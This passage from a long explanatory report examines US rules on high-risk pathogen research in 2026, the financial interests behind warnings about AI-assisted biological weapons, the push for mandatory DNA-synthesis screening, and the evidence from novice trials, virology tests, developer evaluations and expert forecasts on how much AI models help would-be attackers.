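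By 2019 GAO had seen improvement. Currie said agencies had acted on many of the recommendations it had made about laboratories since 2008, though others remained open, including one on documenting shipments of dangerous material.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

A separate dispute concerns experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, often called gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams with NIAID funding reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work could show which natural changes to watch for and help scientists prepare vaccines. Opponents said it created a possible pandemic virus to guard against one that might never appear. They argued that watching for outbreaks and developing broadly effective vaccines were safer ways to prepare.

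In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, one of Dark Winter's designers, estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied that chance by the number of deaths a pandemic might cause and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, replied that his laboratory's precautions made the chance far smaller.

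Like the government's bioterrorism risk assessment, the calculation depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure well. But supporters of biodefense cannot easily dismiss it for that weakness. If a one in 400 chance of a catastrophic attack justifies spending $6 billion a year, a one in 1,000 chance of a laboratory starting a pandemic is a very good reason to stop an experiment or move it somewhere safer.

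After the accidents of 2014, the government paused funding for some of this work on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. COVID-19 made the dispute much more bitter, because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence favors an animal origin. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might fall into the most dangerous category and to write a new policy.

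### The rules in 2026

The White House issued that policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could make a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. It also bans reviving extinct pathogens and creating "mirror" organisms, which would be made of mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. Research that only might have such results can still get funding if a new independent body finds that it falls outside the ban. Work on medical countermeasures remains legal.

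Scientists and their institutions still make the first judgment. Scientists must state in writing whether their projects fall under the policy, and institutions must certify the applications. In 2007 the government's advisory board wanted to leave oversight to institutions' own committees, even though, as Leitenberg noted, a 2004 report had found that most such committees were not doing their existing jobs. The new policy adds checks that those committees lacked. The independent body can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is safe, and a scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

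Critics disagree about whether the policy is too strict. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. An ASM official argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. ASM has an interest in opposing the ban because its members would have to follow it, but the policy's wording also worries some people who want tighter rules.

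Lipsitch is one of them. He thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Gronvall, now at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The article says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay on hold for now. About half involve tuberculosis, an odd focus for a policy against pandemics because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials describe the policy as "a single, clear standard" in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

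The policy's effect depends largely on how agencies interpret phrases such as "substantial risk." It gave them until mid-November to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

NIH is also rewriting its ordinary safety rules, which now cover only research with genetically modified or synthetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Institutions would have to report any incident in a high-containment laboratory, including a potential exposure, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). For the first time, these rules would therefore require reports of accidents with unmodified natural pathogens. Public comment closed on October 19.

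The July policy does not ban privately funded research, and a wider ban would need an act of Congress. However, institutions that also receive federal life sciences money must report any privately funded research that might be dangerous. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. For computational work before that stage, the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are advancing together.

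## Who warns of AI-assisted biological weapons now, and what do they stand to gain?

Current warnings about AI and biological weapons are mostly about biological uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harmful biological work, compared with other resources. The comparison matters because many dangerous facts are already in textbooks and online. A chatbot that repeats a published method may give no uplift, while one that works out why a virus is failing to grow might give a lot.

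Suppose a biology graduate with a library and a search engine has a 2 percent chance of making a dangerous virus, and a chatbot raises this to 3 percent. The uplift is one percentage point, or a 50 percent increase. Someone who wants to alarm people will probably quote the 50 percent, and someone who wants to reassure them will probably quote the one point. Neither figure accounts for whether the graduate wants to make a virus, so an estimate of uplift is only part of a threat assessment.

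AI companies have warned about their own products. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that could help someone with basic training create a known biological threat.

By autumn 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Panjabi's *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026). Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, including one in which a researcher was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. The company banned the accounts. Bill Gates also warned that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological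 attacks.

Panjabi's own warning is more moderate. He points out that an attacker still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers."

### Who gains from alarm, and who loses

Most of those who give these warnings could gain from alarm, but many could also lose from it.

| Party | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A reputation for powerful and responsible products, influence over regulation, government customers | Sales and time given up to safeguards, stricter rules, lawsuits |
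| Startups selling defenses | Investors and customers | Credibility, if the threat does not appear |
| DNA-synthesis companies | Rules that bind cheaper rivals | The cost of checking orders and keeping records |
| Evaluation contractors | More demand for tests | Access to models, if developers dislike the results |
| Research institutes | Grants and attention | Credibility, and freedom to do research if rules tighten |
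| Philanthropic funders | Support for causes they already favor | Money for other causes, and returns on any AI shares they hold |
| Government offices | Budgets, staff and authority | Good relations with an industry their government wants to promote |

The startups have the simplest interest, because their whole market depends on the threat. AI developers sell the product they warn about, so their interest is the most mixed.

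### OpenAI's stake in biodefense

OpenAI has the most extensive known financial ties to biodefense of any AI developer. The first biodefense startup it backed was Valthos, a New York company building software to detect and counter biological threats. OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025) dates the $30 million investment to October 24, 2025. OpenAI contributed only part of that money, although the Miami Herald later credited it with the entire sum. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* lists the venture firms Lux Capital and Founders Fund as investors alongside the OpenAI Startup Fund.

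Kathleen McMahon, a co-founder of Valthos, wrote at the time that "we're running out of time" to put defenses in place. She may be right, but it would also be hard to raise $30 million if investors thought the problem could wait.

Three weeks later OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which uses AI models and laboratory experiments to find new biological risks and develop defenses. Seetharaman (2025) reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that Red Queen Bio grew out of Helix Nano, a drug company that had helped OpenAI create tests of AI's biological risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member, Nicole Seligman, had invested in Helix Nano and were to receive shares in the new company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had an indirect stake that OpenAI valued at less than $2,500.

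A company that helps to write tests of AI's dangers has a sister company that could gain customers from alarming results, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, owns part of that sister company. OpenAI said that the executives with a stake took no part in approving its investment, and that its compliance officer and board members without a conflict of interest reviewed the deal. It also disclosed the shareholdings to a reporter when it announced the deal, which is more than Richard Danzig told some of the officials he advised. But the recusal covered only the decision to invest, and Altman has a financial interest for as long as he holds the shares. The law firm Goodwin (2025), which advised Red Queen Bio on the deal, described the startup as a partner of leading AI laboratories.

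Profit from these startups is a poor explanation for OpenAI's own warnings. The two investments totaled $45 million. Even if OpenAI had supplied all of it, that would have been less than 0.01 percent of the company's value, which a deal with Microsoft had recently put at $500 billion. OpenAI has much more to gain from governments that trust it and use its models.

OpenAI's 2026 biodefense program serves that interest more directly. On May 29 the company launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research introduced in April. It also opened the model to selected US agencies and allied governments. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. According to the Miami Herald, OpenAI briefed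 the White House and several federal agencies before the launch.

A week later OpenAI published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), asking governments to pay for places to test and validate new tools, connect AI to existing public health work, and modernize "procurement pathways," the procedures by which they buy things. Easier procurement would help any supplier of biodefense software, including OpenAI and the startups it has backed. The public could benefit too, since slow purchasing delays useful tools as well as useless ones. OpenAI justifies the whole program by arguing that the skills that make its models risky are spreading anyway, so defenders should get the strongest tools before less responsible people can use similar ones.

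The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owned about a quarter of it after a restructuring in October 2025, is also becoming a large funder. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience," which covers biology but also cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion in the coming years on resilience and curing disease. Researchers who want this money have a reason to take AI's biological risks seriously and to avoid criticizing OpenAI too harshly.

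### Other developers, evaluators and funders

No similar shareholdings are known for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but both companies support biodefense in other ways. On October 24, 2026, the British government announced an independent nonprofit laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) put the new laboratory's backing at up to £300 million. The government is to provide £100 million, OpenAI £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million. Google DeepMind is to collaborate on research and may provide models.

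Only the government's third of the funding is cash. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are contributing credits and access to their models. A company sets the price of its own credits, so £100 million of them may cost it far less than that to provide. The credits also bring in a user that may later find it hard to switch. The laboratory might still benefit greatly, because few public bodies could afford that much computing.

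The Cabinet Office warned that AI could lower barriers to harm and, in the same announcement, promised to make Britain the world leader in "AI-enabled biosecurity." Given that goal, the office gains a new institution from the warning, though it also has to justify the £100 million to taxpayers.

Evaluators face pressure to understate risks as well as to exaggerate them. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests leading AI models for biological risk, sometimes before their release. It also develops systems for detecting outbreaks, and *Building a three day early warning* describes a grant from the OpenAI Foundation for that work. The nonprofit says that the grant can pay only for detection, that the team testing AI models has separate leadership and budgets, and that OpenAI cannot restrict what SecureBio publishes. These protections are sensible, but they can't remove the conflict of interest entirely,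 because both teams belong to one organization and a large funder can decline to renew a grant. The pressure would be to understate the risk from OpenAI's models.

Some grants are too small to be much of a motive for these warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 policy projects to share $1 million, plus up to $1 million more (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). Split equally, the first $1 million would give each project about $71,000. The recipients included the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group in Washington. Scientific American reported that NTI would use the grant for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI.

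Private foundations were paying for biosecurity research long before OpenAI did. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. He has reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. It isn't clear which way such a holding would bias a funder, because alarm could bring customers to a company known for caution or lead to rules that reduce the value of every AI company.

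It is better for a funder to pay for research that could either support or undermine the warnings. The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia to examine whether AI models' scores on biology tests track real laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). If the scores do not, some current warnings will look weaker.

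### The June 2026 letter on synthetic DNA

On June 4, 2026, the day OpenAI published its action plan, the heads of several competing AI companies asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress organized the appeal, according to *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional advisory body, counted 69 signatories (NSCEB, 2026), and more than 50 others have since added their names.

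Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and scientists have known for over two decades how to rebuild viruses from it. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which FAI published in 2026, therefore calls for requiring DNA sellers to compare orders with known dangerous sequences, check that customers are legitimate, and record what they sell. The records matter because a buyer could split a virus into pieces that look harmless individually. Makers of machines that synthesize DNA in a customer's own laboratory would also have to screen.

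The signatories called the evidence on AI's present dangers "genuinely mixed" and wrote of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. They said the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. Some of this caution disappeared in the coverage, much as the condition in the Graham-Talent forecast had. Fortune's headline described the executives as warning that "AI is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons."

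The AI companies would pay almost nothing for the law they requested. DNA sellers and equipment makers would bear the costs, and their customers would face higher prices and delays. The AI executives' signatures are weak evidence of how worried they are, because it's easy to support a safeguard that another industry has to provide. The AI companies may also benefit if screening works, since a chatbot's advice is less dangerous when its user cannot get the DNA.

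Executives from DNA companies also signed, including four from Twist Bioscience and three from Ansa Biotechnologies. Much of the industry has screened orders voluntarily since it formed a consortium for that purpose in 2009, and a Twist vice president chairs the consortium's board. A law requiring screening would mainly raise costs for companies that don't already screen, which would give those that do a commercial advantage. It would also address their fair complaint that careful sellers shouldn't lose orders to careless ones.

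The cost of screening also depends on the tools. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), lists three free screening tools as well as commercial ones. Free software reduces the advantage that large companies would get from a mandate, but someone still has to investigate suspicious orders and verify customers, which is harder for a small company. AEI interviewed companies and scientists who had spoken in favor of screening laws, so they were less likely than others to complain about the burden. AEI received one of OpenAI's August grants six months after the paper came out.

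At least two signatories work at screening companies. Kevin Flyangolts runs Aclid, which sells screening software to DNA companies, and Gary Abel is the chief scientist of Fourth Eon Biosecurity. A law would require DNA sellers to buy a screening service, use a free one or build their own. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, a free screening service, are also early users of GPT-Rosalind under OpenAI's program (The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*).

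Eight of the original 69 signatories worked for OpenAI or its foundation, or had co-founded Valthos or Red Queen Bio. The published list gives everyone's job titles, so a reader could discover most of these connections, but it does not mention Altman's shares in Red Queen Bio.

Several veterans of the earlier dispute signed too, including Danzig; Thomas Inglesby, who helped design Dark Winter; and Kenneth Bernard, President George W. Bush's biodefense adviser. But Richard Ebright, who organized the microbiologists' open letter of 2005, also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. People with such different views and interests are unlikely to have signed for the same selfish reason. Their agreement is better evidence that screening is worthwhile than that any particular estimate of uplift is right.

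NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, called DNA screening a "practical, effective solution" and argued that AI now spreads laboratory knowledge that once took years to acquire. OpenAI had invited proposals earlier in the year for the grants it made in August, so NTI may already have applied when she signed. But NTI had promoted screening for years, and a small grant is unlikely to be why it continues.

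There is little sign so far that the letter changed policy. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a screening bill early in 2026, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. In October Panjabi wrote that the bill had not moved since January. California legislators have considered a similar requirement, but one signatory argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws, and wanted a single federal standard with audits and penalties.

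### The charge of self-serving alarm

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, who was then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of increasingly powerful AI. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

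Clark's essay was about AI in general, and Sacks did not examine any evidence about biological weapons. His charge was about both influence and insincerity. Sacks had his own interests as a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology startups.

Amodei answered a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also noted that the California transparency law his company had supported exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is good evidence against the charge about startups but weaker evidence against the broader suspicion, because a company can also use regulation to gain an advantage over its large rivals.

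In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, then told a worried senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said their aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released many such models, so it stood to lose from the rules LeCun opposed.

LeCun was discussing cyberattacks, but his argument applies at least as well to biology. Anyone can download an open model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The fear that models could help people make biological weapons is therefore a strong argument for restricting open models, which would benefit companies that keep theirs closed. This is the most plausible way alarm about biological weapons could bring AI companies favorable regulation. The June letter is poor evidence that they are attempting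 this, though, because it proposes no limits on AI models. Its signatories include Meta's Wang and the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group that develops open models.

Critics also suspect that the warnings are a form of marketing. A company that says its model knows enough biology to be dangerous is also advertising how much biology the model knows, and OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind on the strength of similar skills. The suspicion is reasonable but difficult to test, since an honest warning would often sound the same. The sacrifices a company makes are more informative. It gives up very little by making a speech, but blocking biology questions annoys paying customers, some of them scientists with good reasons to ask.

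### Reasons to play a danger down

AI developers can also gain by understating a danger, whereas a vaccine seller such as Emergent mostly benefited when officials feared anthrax. A developer that finds its own model dangerous may have to delay the release, filter the model's answers, monitor users and limit some functions to vetted customers. It avoids much of that expense if it decides that the model falls just short of the threshold for these measures. If that decision is wrong, other people would suffer most of the harm.

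Competition adds to this pressure, because one company's weak safeguards could give others a reason to loosen theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment, among other conditions.

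OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company could have avoided that burden by waiting for better evidence, so its decision counts somewhat against the view that it always plays down its risks. The decision also counts against the theory that its warnings are marketing, though the precaution may have improved its reputation.

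The same company can have both incentives. Its executives might exaggerate what AI will do in a few years, or what a rival's open model could do now, while its product managers look for reasons to call the next release safe. The reasons to doubt a general warning in a speech are therefore different from the reasons to doubt a finding about a particular model.

Government rules still leave much of the judgment about risks and safeguards to the developers. On October 6, 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers biosecurity among other risks. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. But Panjabi complained that companies would largely decide for themselves what the safeguards should be and when a risk was serious enough to act on. He wants independent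 evaluators to test models before release, and governments to agree in advance on how to respond to each warning sign. One such sign would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve a laboratory problem that used to require an expert. Evaluators would still need the developers' permission to see an unreleased model unless a law gave them access.

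## What evidence supports the AI warnings?

A biological attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, knows how to make the agent, has the laboratory skill to make it, can get the materials and equipment, and can release it in a way that hurts people. Research on AI covers these five requirements very unevenly, as the table shows.

| Kind of evidence | Knowledge | Laboratory skill | Access to materials | Intent | Attack |
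|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials with novices | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trials on a computer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Virology tests of AI models | The model's, not a user's | No | No | No | No |
| Developers' evaluations | Yes | Mostly no | Partly | No | No |
| Expert forecasts | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |
| Cases of misuse | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

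An AI system can help a lot with one step of a biological attack and still raise the overall chance of success only slightly. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 50 percent chance of working out what to do, a 5 percent chance of managing the laboratory work and a 10 percent chance of getting the materials. The chance of succeeding at all three is 0.25 percent (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1). An AI system that supplied all the missing knowledge would raise this to 0.5 percent, and better answers could not raise it further. One that raised the chance of managing the laboratory work from 5 to 20 percent would raise the total to 1 percent. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle, as critics of the earlier bioterrorism warnings argued, then evidence about AI's effect on that skill matters most.

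### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

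Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. This is only weak evidence against uplift, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or to do nothing. A trial like this finds no significant difference about 95 percent of the time if AI does nothing, and 64 percent of the time if it doubles the odds. After seeing no significant difference, that person should think there is only about a 60 percent chance that AI does nothing.

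Other results from the trial suggest AI helped a little. In the group with AI, 69 percent kept human cells growing, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

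The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and chemicals to use, and beginners had trouble getting accurate ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the argument that laboratory skill is hard to pass on in writing. But more than half of the people without AI grew cells successfully, which experts had expected to be difficult for that reason. Some of this skill is apparently easier to learn from videos than the argument implies.

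The trial left out several obstacles. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. The trial also tested only novices, with models that are now more than a year old.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker. Each had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication, though neither controlled the design. AI companies could benefit from a finding of little uplift. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from, which would have made the result hard to bias.

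The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has reported a larger effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

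These findings do not necessarily conflict with Active Site's. Writing a workable plan draws more on knowledge than on laboratory skill, and novices who succeed with AI might also have succeeded without it, as five people in Cambridge did.

### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices far more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI also scored higher than the experts.

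The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The trial was also not fully randomized. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and some had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. Still, these flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. The novices were evidently not making full use of the models' abilities, so uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same.

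The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers. Both could gain from interest in such tests. It would be useful for an independent group to repeat the trial, but the main result fits the British government's finding about written plans.

The 2026 review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also points out that experts in neighboring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts may be more worrying than novices because they already have laboratory skill, but neither trial tested them.

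The first studies found much less evidence of risk. In January 2024, researchers at RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That month, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 slightly improved their answers, but the gains weren't statistically significant. In December 2024, the paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that research on the subject was often speculative or used weak methods, and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

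Later studies provide clear evidence that AI improves novices' performance on computer tasks. They also include at least one large, carefully designed laboratory trial, but it did not show that AI enables novices to make a virus they could not make otherwise.

### Models against virologists

The best-known comparison of AI with experts uses the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio researchers helped develop. Its 279 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories and exclude explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

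The virologists' low scores partly reflect how the test works. Someone taking it has to pick out every correct statement from a list, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A random guess on a list of five statements has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1 percent on the 107 questions without images. That is far better than guessing. They also had to work without the colleagues a virologist would normally ask about a failing experiment.

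Even so, the test matters to the argument about laboratory skill, because scientists usually learn troubleshooting by practice. A model that can work out why an experiment failed can supply some of that experience. But Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on this test, and they still helped novices very little. A high score shows that a model can give good advice when an expert writes the question, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

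In November 2026 the developers of a model called Beam ranked it among the best performers on the test. They cautioned that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

### Developers' own evaluations

Developers test their models before release and decide which safeguards each one needs. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

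In its *System Card* (2026) of September 1, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty." Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, is the same model with filters that block many biology requests. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organizations access to Mythos 5.1, the looser version.

In its June assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic had already called the decision on CB-2 much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic said separately that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

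In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out how much the September decision depended on evaluations run by people. Expert judges can assess an open-ended research plan, which an automatic test may not be able to do. But their evaluations are slow and expensive, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them, especially if they can't use the model without its safeguards.

Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger stricter biological safeguards in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). One of its tests gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had Claude without its safeguards, while the others had only basic internet resources, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans.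 Zhang and colleagues report that the trial showed notable uplift and contributed to the decision.

This was a small test of planning on paper. Nevertheless, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with such a trial. The institute is an advocacy group that wants stricter controls on AI, and it apparently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study.

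Active Site's laboratory trial also gave novices unfiltered access to Claude Opus 4, among other models. Its developer could not rule out that the model was dangerous, yet the novices did no better on the core tasks than people without AI. The two results are compatible, since "could not rule out" is a low bar and the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the odds either. But a safety level is therefore weak evidence of actual uplift, as is OpenAI's precautionary "High" rating for ChatGPT agent. Such decisions make sense because a company that waits for proof may act too late, but they cannot prove that the danger exists.

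The fear of new weapons is based on different evidence. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that scientists recently showed AI can be used to produce novel viruses. This is evidence of what scientists can do with AI and a laboratory, so we can learn little from it about novices. Guerra wants several layers of defense in place before such abilities are undeniably advanced. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote that progress in biological AI tools was steady and incremental that spring. She also found that AI coding agents were making computational biology easier to take up.

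### Forecasts of the yearly risk

Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole attack, so they have asked experts to estimate how likely one is. In the most recent survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues first asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's trial. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions.

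| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate. This may be partly chance, since there were only 17 of them, but they greatly overestimated how well even the group without AI would do. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. If so, virologists may also overestimate how much a novice could do with a model's advice.

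The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, but they disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Their median estimate fell to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The answers also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's estimates, so some of this may have been conformity.

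They also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median risk would then be 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would only about double the risk of an outbreak, which is reasonable if most people who could make a virus don't want to use it, and if accidents account for some of the risk.

An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute produced a more alarming figure. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The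 1.5 percent is therefore not an estimate of the risk at the time, although o3's score suggests that AI was already close to meeting at least one of the conditions. The experts gave these answers before anyone knew how little the models had helped in the laboratory.

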